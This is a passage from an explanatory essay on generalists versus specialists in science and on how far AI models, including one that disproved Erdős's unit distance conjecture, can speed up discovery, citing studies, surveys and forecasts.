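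All these generalists were pure mathematicians. Someone who works in both number theory and geometry has far less to learn than someone who works in both geometry and medicine. Soviet results also added to what Western mathematicians knew without overturning it. Teodoridis and colleagues warn that specialists might lose their advantage in a scientific revolution, and the rise of quantum mechanics suggests the same.

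### When a device replaces an expert

New technology can also change whom a team needs. In November 2010 Microsoft released the Kinect, a $150 accessory that let people control video games by moving their bodies. Hackers quickly worked out how to connect it to an ordinary computer, so any laboratory could afford motion sensing. *Understanding Team Knowledge Production* (Teodoridis, 2017) uses this event to study how the cost of a technology affects who is on a research team.

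The Kinect, a cheap games accessory, partly replaced specialists in motion sensing and made it easier for specialists from other areas to take part. Teodoridis finds that generalists helped to bring in these outside specialists. For example, a group studying how stroke patients learn to walk again might once have needed an expert to build and run its sensors. With a Kinect, it might need only someone who knew enough about both computing and medicine to see that the device could track patients' movements.

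So when specialist skill becomes cheap to buy, knowing what to use it for becomes more valuable. But the Kinect only made motion sensing easier to use. Inventing a better sensor would still take someone who understood the existing ones in detail. The Kinect is also just one example, and few technologies become so cheap so suddenly.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how each team measures success. Nee and colleagues count citations over about four years, which should favor deep authors because they know what their colleagues are working on and can give them something to use immediately. Risha and Lin count how often a paper displaces the work before it, which is closer to originality but depends on a flawed index. None of the teams follows papers for several decades, so they could miss work that was slow to be understood. From the same evidence, a funder who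 wants reliable progress and one who wants a few surprises could sensibly support different people.

The choice of measure can reverse a result. Lin and colleagues find that generalists publish less than specialists, but the generalist mathematicians had published more before 1990. Teodoridis and colleagues point out that the second result is partly automatic, since someone with more papers has more chances to appear in several subfields. Lin and colleagues designed β to avoid this problem, but it may have the opposite one. If people enter new fields quickly at first and then slow down, those with few papers will tend to have a high β.

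The hardest problem is that people choose whether to be broad. Most scientists in Risha's data kept the same style throughout their careers, and Lin and colleagues find that students tend to resemble their supervisors. Perhaps only unusually able people can publish in several fields, in which case generalists would have done well whatever they chose. Or perhaps people change fields because they are struggling, which would make breadth look worse than it is. Researchers who moved because a paper they relied on was retracted saw their impact fall, which suggests that breadth suits those who seek it more than those forced into it.

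A more direct test of polymaths would compare people who were first author of a highly cited paper in each of two distant fields with specialists whose first success was just as great and came at the same age. It would also have to include everyone who tried a second field and failed, to avoid counting only the moves that worked.

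## What machine intelligence can do with knowledge from every field

AI companies have used machines to run something close to an experiment that no funder could run with people, which is to have a group master every field and then count their discoveries. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, and in doing so it absorbs much of what people have published on every subject. If discovery depended only on existing knowledge, a language model should start making discoveries almost as soon as people start using it.

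### Patel's question

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, why language models, which had memorised nearly everything people had written, had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who remembered so much would have noticed an overlooked cure. Swanson, after all, had identified fish oil as a candidate just by reading what two groups of specialists had published.

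The writer Noah Carl reports that Amodei wasn't sure of the reason but expected larger models to change this. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025), a post on an economics blog, cites a quip from 2023 that the models probably had made such connections and nobody had asked them. By 2025 the post's author was less sure, and Patel still had not heard a good answer. The software engineer Sean Goedecke suggested that people had not yet built the tools to ask properly, and that with the right prompts a model might combine the right pieces of its knowledge.

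In *LLM Daydreaming*, the writer Gwern looked for the answer in how people think. People learn from their own thoughts, and their minds keep making connections while they rest. An ordinary language model learns nothing after its training ends and does nothing until given a task. Gwern therefore proposed a kind of daydream. A program would pick two facts at random, prompt one model to find a surprising link between them, and prompt a second to judge whether the link was any good. The program would store the good links for use in later pairs.

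Nearly all pairs of facts would be worthless, and Gwern guesses that the search could make a model up to twenty times as expensive to use. A million facts make about 500 billion pairs, so trying every pair once would cost $5 billion even at one cent each. As in Weitzman's model of recombination, progress would depend on how many combinations people could afford to test.

The early models' failure is only weak evidence that knowledge isn't enough. Those models had read what people published, which leaves out tacit skills and most failed experiments. People miss connections too. Millions must have looked at maps on which South America seems to fit against Africa without suggesting that continents move.

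### Training models to reason

From late 2024, companies released models with an extra stage of training. In an interview on the *Limitless* podcast, Dwarkesh Patel describes how developers take a model that has learned from internet text and have it solve mathematics and coding puzzles. A computer can check the answers, so the training can reinforce whatever steps led to correct ones. These reasoning models may work on a question for a long time before they answer, trying one approach after another.

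These models resemble the imagined society that has the same library as its neighbour but reasons ten times as fast. However, developers usually changed the data, computing power and training method together, so nobody can attribute the improvement to reasoning alone. Practice on puzzles also teaches techniques, which are part of the knowledge stock.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wants to build a "cognitive core" that reasons well but stores few facts. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi doubts that this can fully work, because someone who was just as clever but knew far less would make worse judgements in practice, as young people often do.

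A cleaner test is to take one trained model and vary only how long it works on each problem. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it reported that accuracy on competition mathematics rose with thinking time. Extra time doesn't add to the knowledge stored in the model, so reasoning must matter in its own right. But competition problems have known solutions, so this result did not yet show whether more reasoning helps a model make discoveries.

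Some researchers doubted that this kind of reasoning would lead to discoveries. In January 2026, Tom Zahavy argued in *LLMs can't jump* that models could find patterns and were getting good at deduction, but could not invent new explanations from scarce data, as Einstein did with general relativity. Within four months a model had made a major discovery, though in mathematics, where deduction matters more.

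### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* gives the example of nine dots, which make eight such pairs when placed an inch apart in a row and 12 in a three-by-three grid. For large n, a row gives about n pairs and an ordinary grid about 2n.

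Erdős found that a grid has many more pairs of points one unit apart if the unit is longer than the gap between neighbouring points. On a grid with gaps of 1, the squared distance between two points is a² + b², where a and b are the steps across and up. The number 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Each of these sums gives eight directions, because the two numbers can swap places and either can be negative. A point well inside a large grid therefore has 16 others at a distance of √65. Each pair involves two points, so n points make about 8n such pairs. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes each of these distances 1.

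Some larger numbers are sums of two squares in even more ways. The best are products of primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17. Their product, 1,105, gives about 16n pairs. But longer distances need larger grids, so the gains come slowly. For a well-chosen grid, Erdős showed that the number of pairs is at least:

n^(1 + c/log log n)

Here c is a constant. As n grows, log log n grows without limit, but very slowly, so the exponent falls towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could avoid this. If he was right, every large enough set would have fewer than n^1.01 pairs, and the same would be true for any other fixed exponent above 1. He eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. In 1984 three mathematicians proved that the exponent can't exceed 4/3, and neither the upper nor the lower limit improved much after that.

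In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its general-purpose reasoning models had disproved the conjecture. The model was not built for mathematics, and the company had been testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems.

### A grid in many dimensions

The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Among these numbers, some ordinary primes split into factors. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which is one unit from zero because 3² + 4² = 5². Primes that split therefore give steps of length 1, and Erdős obtained more steps by using more primes.

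The model's proof keeps the primes fixed and uses more complicated number systems, of higher and higher degree, from algebraic number theory. The whole numbers of a high-degree system form a grid in a space of many dimensions. One ordinary prime can split into many factors in such a system, and different combinations of these factors give a great many steps of length 1.

The proof takes the grid points inside a limited region and projects them onto a plane. It uses a special number system in which a step of length 1 in this projection also has length 1 in every other such projection. No such step therefore goes far in any direction, and enough of them end at another point in the region.

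The new exponent depends on how quickly the number of points and the number of unit steps from each point grow as the degree rises. As an invented example, suppose each increase in degree multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and the number of steps from each point by 2. After ten increases there are 10^30 points, with about 1,000 steps from each. Since 2 is about 1,000^0.1, the number of pairs stays close to n^1.1 however far the degree rises.

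This works only if the grid doesn't thin out too much as the degree rises. In 1964 Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved that the thinning stays bounded in some infinite sequences of number systems. Later number theorists showed how to make chosen primes split in every system in such a sequence.

The model proved that some fixed exponent above 1 is possible but did not calculate its value. A team of mathematicians simplified the proof and obtained an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10^−38, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. Sawin (2026) then raised it to 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*. This exponent exceeds the one in Erdős's formula only for extremely large sets. If c were 1, n would need more than 10^30 digits.

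### Why people had missed it

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues, contains the simplified proof and their thoughts on why nobody had found one before. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, thinks a discoverer had to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove the conjecture, believe that other number systems were worth exploring, and know enough of the theory to see that existing results could complete the proof.

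Suppose each condition held for one in ten capable mathematicians, and the four were unrelated. Only one in 10,000 would have met all four. Removing any one condition would have made the discovery ten times as likely, so it makes little sense to credit a single advantage with the whole result. But the remarks give some idea of how much each advantage mattered.

Few people knew both the problem and the number theory used to solve it. Noga Alon believes that everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, but that most were not experts in that theory. Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood are experts in number theory, but neither had come across the problem. Daniel Litt suspects that mathematics has missed some good results because of such divisions.

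Even people who knew the problem well seldom doubted the conjecture. Timothy Gowers had thought about it a little but never considered trying to disprove it. He suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to find it. For this proof, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, and the second would be to generalise the best known construction. Will Sawin supplied another, which is to try number systems of increasing degree. Gowers guesses that the full list would be fairly short, and much shorter than the list for a celebrated proof about the number of different distances among n points.

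Wood goes further, believing that the nine would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's proof. That is easy to believe in hindsight, and the experience of the number theorist Jacob Tsimerman is a reason for caution. He had briefly tried, without success, to build a counterexample from number systems of limited degree. He had also thought of letting the degree rise, but found the idea "very scary" because there are so many ways to set it up and most such attempts fail.

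Sawin explains why a sensible person might have stopped there. Enlarging the grid within any single number system gives essentially Erdős's old bound, and the calculation gives no reason to expect that a higher degree would help.

Tsimerman had the breadth and was willing to doubt the conjecture, so what he lacked was persistence, or a reason to persist. The model worked through hundreds of pages of reasoning. According to Shankar, it spent most of them trying to find a counterexample, moved quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, and became methodical once it reached the crucial one. But outside experts saw only an edited version of the reasoning, so they can't say how many dead ends the full version contained. Wood also points out that one success doesn't show how often models claim proofs that turn out to be wrong.

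The disproof is good evidence that how fast people make discoveries depends on more than existing knowledge. The theorem of Golod and Shafarevich had been in print for 62 years before anyone used it on this problem. Defenders of the reduction thesis can rightly attribute part of the delay to what Mokyr calls access cost, which was high for geometers and which the model lowered. But Tsimerman already had access, and would have needed more time, or more confidence that the time would be well spent.

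OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck says that the model invented nothing fundamentally new and "just executed like an amazing mathematician". Shankar calls its ideas original and ingenious. Both descriptions seem fair, because the model used existing tools in a way nobody had before.

Once the connection was public, mathematicians soon built on it, without needing a model's breadth or patience. *Congruent copies of finite patterns in planar point sets* (2026) extends the construction from pairs of points to copies of any finite pattern. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) grew out of an attempt to use high-degree number systems on another question about distances. *One Arithmetic Gadget, Two Problems* (Solymosi, 2026) combines the same construction with a recent one for sets whose members have unusually few different sums and products.

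### Looking for links on purpose

Robin Hanson suggests a more systematic way to use the knowledge in models. He argues on Overcoming Bias that experts in different fields hold many beliefs that can't all be true, because they rarely check their conclusions against those of other fields. A model could take two distant fields, check whether their conclusions conflict, and replace any that do with a consistent view. Repeating this for other pairs might produce a burst of progress. Hanson expects obstacles and allows that models may not reason well enough, but he thinks people should try.

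Finding a contradiction is often easier than resolving it. In the 1860s the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was at most a few hundred million years old, while many geologists thought it must be much older. The conflict was well known, but nobody could settle it until physicists discovered radioactivity and used it to date rocks. Hanson's method should work best where the evidence already exists but people have failed to compare it. In the unit distance problem, geometry needed a tool that number theory already had, and there was no contradiction between the two fields to resolve.

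Hoel expects AI to help human polymaths instead. He divides thinkers into those limited by expertise and those limited by creativity, and argues that expertise has gradually become the main limit because contributing to a field takes ever deeper knowledge. If models supply the expertise, creative people could presumably work in many fields again. The Kinect had a similar effect on a small scale. It made motion sensing cheap, so knowing what to use it for became more valuable.

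But people who borrow expertise must still judge whether it is right. Litt quickly convinced himself that the unit distance proof was correct because he already knew the theory of such number systems. A creative geometer without that training would have had to trust the model or find someone like Litt. The discovery also didn't need a human polymath. People chose the problem, but the model connected the fields, which polymaths are supposed to be good at. Hoel may be right that more people will be able to work in several fields, but a person's breadth may become less valuable if machines can provide it.

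### Are models' ideas worth testing?

A mathematician can check a proof at a desk, but testing an idea in biology may take a year in a laboratory. Scientists therefore have to decide which ideas are worth testing. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge ideas that models had generated from the scientists' own papers.

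The team collected 121,640 recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They gave 26 models the question behind each paper and some background, but not the authors' hypotheses, and asked for new ones. The 6,749 authors who took part each rated five of the new hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and how likely they were to be true, and said how willing they would be to pursue them. Of these authors, 5,259 gave usable ratings.

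Nineteen of the models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1, answered without extended reasoning. The other seven were reasoning models, such as o1, o3, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1. All 26 are older than the model that solved the unit distance problem, so the study is mainly evidence about an earlier generation of models.

Reasoning already made a difference in that generation of models. Models that didn't reason at length tended to propose much the same hypotheses, while the reasoning models' hypotheses were about as varied as the human authors'. Model size alone did not explain the difference.

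However, the models rarely suggested that an expected effect might not exist. Authors proposed this in only 0.8 per cent of papers, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6 per cent of the cases where an author had proposed it, no model did. One likely reason is that scientists rarely publish negative results, so the models' training data contains few of them. An OpenAI model did overturn a famous conjecture by Erdős, but according to Scientific American, OpenAI's researchers had asked it whether he was right, so the question already raised the possibility that he was wrong.

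The scientists cared more about whether a hypothesis was probably true than whether it was novel, and they preferred hypotheses that resembled their own work. Senior scientists were less willing than others to pursue any of the hypotheses, although they rated the quality of the hypotheses about the same. Scientists might therefore be least inclined to test a model's most valuable suggestions from a distant field.

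Bao and colleagues can't say whether people or models have better ideas, because the scientists rated only hypotheses that they knew models had written. Two earlier studies by Si and colleagues, summarised in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), directly compared human and model ideas for research on language technology. Reviewers who didn't know the source of each idea rated the models' ideas 5.64 for novelty on average and the human ideas 4.84.

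Then 43 researchers each spent roughly a hundred hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. When reviewers judged the finished projects, the models' ideas had lost their lead. Their effectiveness score fell from 6.00 to 4.13, while the score for human ideas barely changed, from 4.83 to 4.78. The final gap could be due to chance, and the ideas dated from 2024. Even so, the large fall suggests that an idea's appeal on paper is a poor guide to its value.

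Gwern's daydreaming program would need a reliable judge, and models were poor judges in Bao's study. Their ratings correlated only weakly with the scientists' ratings, at most 0.35. They also favoured other models' hypotheses. On a scale from 1 to 9, DeepSeek R1 gave those hypotheses an average of 7.30 for novelty and gave the authors' own hypotheses 6.20.

Training helped when Bao and colleagues taught a fairly small model to predict the scientists' preferences. In 69 per cent of pairs of biology hypotheses, the model picked the one that the scientist had found more novel. Two reviewers of the same conference papers agreed on which was better about 61 per cent of the time. That is a different task, but it suggests that 69 per cent is respectable.

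Even a good judge of individual ideas could miss that the ideas as a group are too similar. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that when many researchers rely on the same models, each idea can be new compared with past work yet closely resemble what everyone else's model is suggesting. A thousand human polymaths would have read different books, so their ideas would probably vary more.

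### One broad model or many narrow ones?

The unit distance proof came from a model that had learned from text on every subject. In *Building an AI Polymath*, the astrophysicist Shirley Ho (2026) thinks text is not enough and proposes a model that would also learn directly from the data of many sciences, such as telescope images, medical scans and simulations of flowing liquids. The systems that different sciences study often obey the same laws, such as the conservation of energy, so what a model learns from one science might help with another. This would be especially useful in fields with little data of their own.

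Ho describes a simple test of whether learning one field helps a model in another. Researchers train one model on field A and then on field B, train another only on field B with the same amount of computing, and compare how well they do on B. In early tests, models that had first learned from simulations of oceans or biological fluids did better at problems in aerodynamics and astrophysics. These results are encouraging, but all of these problems involve fluids and closely related equations, so they are little evidence that a model which has studied fluids would be better at genetics. Ho acknowledges that nobody has a good measure of how much knowledge passes between fields, and that every instrument records data differently.

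Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue for narrower systems because a model has limited capacity and learning one task can make it worse at another. Their main example is AlphaFold, a system designed only to predict the shapes of proteins, which it does far better than earlier methods. They think a system that had to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry would be very unlikely to beat a specialist at either task.

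Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is best for every possible problem. The theorem is less damaging to Ho's plan than it sounds, because it covers every problem anyone could define, including endless ones with no pattern, while the sciences study a single world whose parts have a lot in common. They accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure. The dispute is therefore largely about how much structure the sciences share, which Ho's test could measure one pair of fields at a time.

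In *Emergence is Overrated*, the philosopher Daniel Kilov (2026) questions whether broad intelligence needs a common core. Three other researchers had argued that real intelligence does more with less, as physicists do when they use one law for both gravity and electric charge. Kilov replies that human experts mostly rely on a large store of specific patterns. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Neurologists do poorly at diagnosing heart disease. Kilov argues that if people still count as intelligent, so should a machine made of millions of narrow experts, which he calls an archipelago.

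One of Kilov's examples suggests that such a machine might have useful knowledge but fail to see where it applies. In a 1980 experiment, people read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays that would damage healthy tissue at full strength. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Only three of 15 people found this answer when the story was presented as part of a memory test. Everyone found it in another version, where the experimenters told them to use the story as a hint.

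The people in the memory test had the knowledge they needed but did not see its relevance. An archipelago of experts could fail in the same way if it had one expert in geometry and another in number theory but nothing to connect them. Some part of the machine would need enough knowledge of both fields to identify when one could help with the other. Many large models already combine the two designs by sending each piece of text to a few specialised parts of a single network. Goldfeder and colleagues count this as a success for specialisation, but the network still needs something broad to choose which parts to use.

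## How much machine intelligence speeds up discovery

Even a machine that could see where every field's ideas apply would speed up discovery only if thinking were the limiting factor. Some forecasters expect a large speedup. *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech, collects predictions by the heads of AI companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects a "golden era" of discovery within ten years, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks AI will compress 50 to 100 years of research in biology and medicine into five to ten. In October 2026 the economics writer Noah Smith titled an essay *A golden age of science is coming*. MIT FutureTech calls its own view "cautiously ambivalent".

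### Four ways to go faster

The most direct way to speed up discovery is to add researchers. A person needs more than twenty years to become a scientist, but a company can copy a trained model onto another computer in the time it takes to transfer the file. The number of machine researchers therefore depends mainly on the supply of chips and electricity.

Copying also gets around the burden of knowledge, because every copy of a model that has learned a field starts with all of that learning. It is less clear whether AI helps people learn a field faster. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in which 573 consultants attempted data science tasks that neither they nor ChatGPT could do alone. Consultants with ChatGPT and some training in using it scored higher than the others on three tasks, though not as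 high as expert data scientists. Afterwards, without ChatGPT, they showed no sign of being better at answering technical questions.

Models can also look for connections between fields, as one did in the unit distance problem. In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes using Anthropic's model Claude to build a toolkit for exact calculations. Similar calculations arise in very different sciences, and Claude found uses for the toolkit in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. Many of these connections were correct but unremarkable, so Schwartz worked with experts in each field to find questions they cared about.

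Finally, machines can carry out the steps of a project faster. AI agents are models that can use tools and keep working with little supervision. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of agents a topic, access to the literature and an instruction to make useful progress and not stop, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months.

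### A century in a decade

The research organisation Forethought argues in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while the research effort that AI could supply has been growing about 25-fold a year. The AI figure combines a roughly tenfold yearly fall in the cost of running a model of a given ability with a 2.5-fold yearly rise in the computing power available to run models. AI's faster growth makes little difference to total research effort while machines do only a tiny share of the world's research. Once they do as much as people, which Forethought expects within two decades and perhaps much sooner, total effort starts to grow at the machines' rate.

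Forethought then uses an ideas production function to estimate how much research effort would have to grow to fit a century of progress into a decade. Its answer is about 600-fold over the decade, which is a little less than doubling every year. A simplified calculation gives a similar result. Suppose researchers never duplicate one another's work, so that progress depends only on their total effort. If today's workforce puts in 1 unit of effort a year and grows by 4 per cent a year, it will put in about 1,240 units over the next century. A workforce that doubles every year puts in 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512, or 1,023 units, in ten years.

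In Forethought's conservative scenario, machine effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort. The simplified calculation then gives a total over ten years of 2.4 million times this year's effort, which a human workforce growing at 4 per cent a year would take about 290 years to supply. Forethought's own estimate is slightly more than 300 years. This is only about three times as much progress as in the doubling case, from two thousand times as much effort. The forecast is therefore hard to overturn by disputing the growth rates. Even if machine effort were a thousand times smaller, the decade would still bring a century of progress.

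The calculation's weak point is that it treats research as pure thought. Forethought acknowledges that research also needs experiments and equipment, and allows for them by assuming that a century of progress would take ten times as much thinking. This allowance works only if more thinking can always make up for a shortage of laboratories or of time to run trials. If it can't, physical work will limit progress however much thinking is added.

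### The slowest step

A simple formula shows where that ceiling lies. Suppose machines speed up some of the steps in a project and leave the others alone. Let p be the share of the project's time that goes into the steps they speed up, and s how many times as fast those steps become. The whole project then runs faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The denominator is the project's new length as a fraction of its old length. The steps that aren't sped up still take 1 − p, and the others shrink from p to p/s. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors.

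Take a ten-month project with six months of reading, calculating and writing and four months of experiments, so that p is 0.6. If machines make the desk work ten times as fast, it takes 0.6 months and the project takes 4.6, which is 2.2 times as fast as before. If the desk work took no time at all, the experiments would still take four months, so the project can never run more than 2.5 times as fast. Other values of p give very different ceilings:

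| Share of time sped up (p) | s = 2 | s = 10 | s = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Making the fast steps faster soon adds little. If machines speed up 60 per cent of the time (p = 0.6), making those steps a hundred times as fast instead of ten raises the overall speed-up only from 2.2 to 2.5 times. Keeping the steps ten times as fast but extending machines to 90 per cent of the time raises it from 2.2 to 5.3 times. Amodei's forecast amounts to a tenfold overall speed-up, so under this formula machines would have to speed up more than 90 per cent of the time spent on biology and medicine.

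### What the formula misses

The formula gives the length of one project, but the pace of discovery depends on how many projects people finish. If the four months of experiments are mostly spent waiting for cultures to grow, a researcher can start the next project in the meantime. Without machines, she needs six months of desk work for each project and finishes two a year. With machines, she needs 0.6 months and could finish twenty, a tenfold gain that is well above the formula's ceiling of 2.5. Each project would still take 4.6 months from start to finish.

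To do this, she needs room for six or seven experiments at once. With only one bench, she can finish three projects a year. Running projects side by side also doesn't speed up a chain of experiments in which each depends on the last. The Oxford team, for example, had to see whether penicillin cured mice before giving it to a policeman.

Machines can also shorten experiments by simulating them. If a simulation replaced three of the four months of experiments, the ten-month project would take 1.6 months, about a sixth as long. Forethought gives the example of AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Determining them in the laboratory might have taken millions of researcher-years. But a simulation's accuracy is limited by the data used to build it. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that larger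 and more complex experiments need more complex models, and that the data to train them is hard to get.

Forethought has two further replies to worries about bottlenecks. First, abundant machine thinking would make each experiment more informative, because it would be worth putting the equivalent of millions of years of human work into designing the best ones. Second, overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest fields don't limit the total. If a fifth of all research went fifty times as fast and the rest did not change, the average pace would be almost eleven times today's.

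The point about experiments is persuasive, since many laboratories run experiments that turn out to be uninformative. The point about averages is weaker, because few people would call a decade with centuries of progress in mathematics and almost none in medicine a century of progress. Fields also depend on one another, so slow fields would eventually hold up some of the fast ones that need their measurements.

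The formula also errs in the other direction. It overstates the speedup because it assumes that machines create no new work, but somebody has to check what they produce.

### What scientists report

Three AI companies studied how scientists use their products in the autumn of 2026. All three have a commercial interest in the results, but their studies are the largest available, and not all of them are favorable to the products.

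*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. A scientist who does 40 hours' work in 33 works about 1.2 times as fast.

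However, 44 per cent said that their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, such as experiments or data collection, and 41 per cent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Among those who saved time, 46 per cent spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. If the seven hours don't already account for checking, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on it is left with about five.

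One would expect this if machines had sped up only the early steps. But Hall points out that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have over-represented frequent AI users. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the team had not examined the quality of the waiting hypotheses, though he suspected that many were worth considering. Laboratories are holding up discovery only if the waiting hypotheses are good, since little is lost by leaving poor ones untested.

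OpenAI's study, *Science at the Frontier* by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), covered 1,819 academic scientists who had joined a programme that gave them a more advanced version of ChatGPT. They sent 580,186 messages about their scientific work over about a month, and software sorted these messages by task. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. Requests for the AI to carry out research from start to finish made up only 0.4 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). Scientists followed up about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or changes, and they did so more often when the task needed more expertise.

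In a survey of 251 of these scientists, respondents estimated that the same work would take 1.9 times as long without AI. This gain is much larger than in Google's study, perhaps because respondents had applied for more access to AI and then volunteered for a survey about it. The figure is also an average over eight kinds of work. If it weights them equally, a speedup on a task that takes one hour a week counts as much as the same speedup on a task that takes twenty.

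The same scientists imagined an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI. Nearly all expected AI to bring it forward, 72 per cent by at least three years and 22 per cent by at least seven. The typical respondent therefore expected discovery to be between 1.4 and 3.3 times as fast. Even keen users of AI mostly expected far less than a tenfold speed-up.

The Chinese news report *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) adds that about 45 per cent of those surveyed thought the time they spent checking and correcting answers limited AI's value. It also quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who doubts the estimates because people are bad at judging their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are even worse at it.

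Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) explains that scientists used Claude most for tasks that AI already does well, and less for those they considered most important for discovery. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), reports that data analysis and writing each made up about a third of the sessions in the ordinary chat product. The 528 researchers surveyed ranked generating ideas and collecting data as most important, but few sessions involved either. Scientists hardly used Claude for most physical tasks.

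Anthropic's economists also modelled AI's potential effect on research output. In statistics and computer science, they estimate that today's AI could roughly double output, and that automating every non-physical step could multiply it by 15 or 16. They present these figures as scenarios, not forecasts. If the bottleneck formula applied, a ceiling of 16 would mean that physical steps take about 6 per cent of research time in these fields. In biology and chemistry, laboratory work limits the gains much more, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026).

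None of the three studies counted discoveries. They are good evidence about which tasks scientists hand over to AI, but weaker evidence about how much time this saves.

### More papers on fewer topics

Publication records provide evidence of productivity that doesn't rely on scientists' own estimates. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers had used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.4 years earlier. But AI use was also associated with a 4.6 per cent narrower range of research topics and 22 per cent less engagement between scientists.

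The individual gains are probably overstated, because ambitious and well-funded scientists are more likely to adopt a new tool and would have published more anyway. Much of the evidence comes from before chatbots, when using AI usually meant training a model on a large data set. This may explain the narrowing, since these models work best on topics that already have plenty of data.

A narrowing of 4.6 per cent is small compared with a tripling of output, but it matters more if the dropped topics are the ones where new fields begin. AI can also broaden research. AlphaFold seems to have helped researchers work out protein structures in little-studied areas, because it provided predictions where there were no experimental results yet.

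Most scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey said that AI gave them better access to insights from other disciplines and broadened their research agenda, but nearly half said that it encouraged them to choose safer projects. Someone who can finish a routine project in half the time has more reason to do routine projects. AI may therefore increase the number of results faster than the number of important results.

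### Proofs and experiments

Machines have already produced important results quickly in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the claim that certain points of a function connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line. By 2020 mathematicians had proved that at least 42 per cent of them do. In August 2026 an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the hypothesis. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount that Claude generated more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about sixty other agents and raised the figure to more than 66 per cent. In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the whole hypothesis.

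In September, about ten thousand OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. By an outside estimate, such a run would cost an ordinary customer several million dollars, perhaps as much as ten million. The rate of discovery in mathematics now depends partly on how many agents people can afford to run.

Mathematics suits machines because almost every step, including the checking, takes place on a computer. OpenAI's agents needed only 17 more hours to write their proof in Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof. The bottleneck has moved to people, who still have to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one mathematicians meant and decide whether it is worth knowing. The mathematician Terence Tao has argued that verification, explanation and acceptance by other mathematicians are becoming the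 slow part of mathematics.

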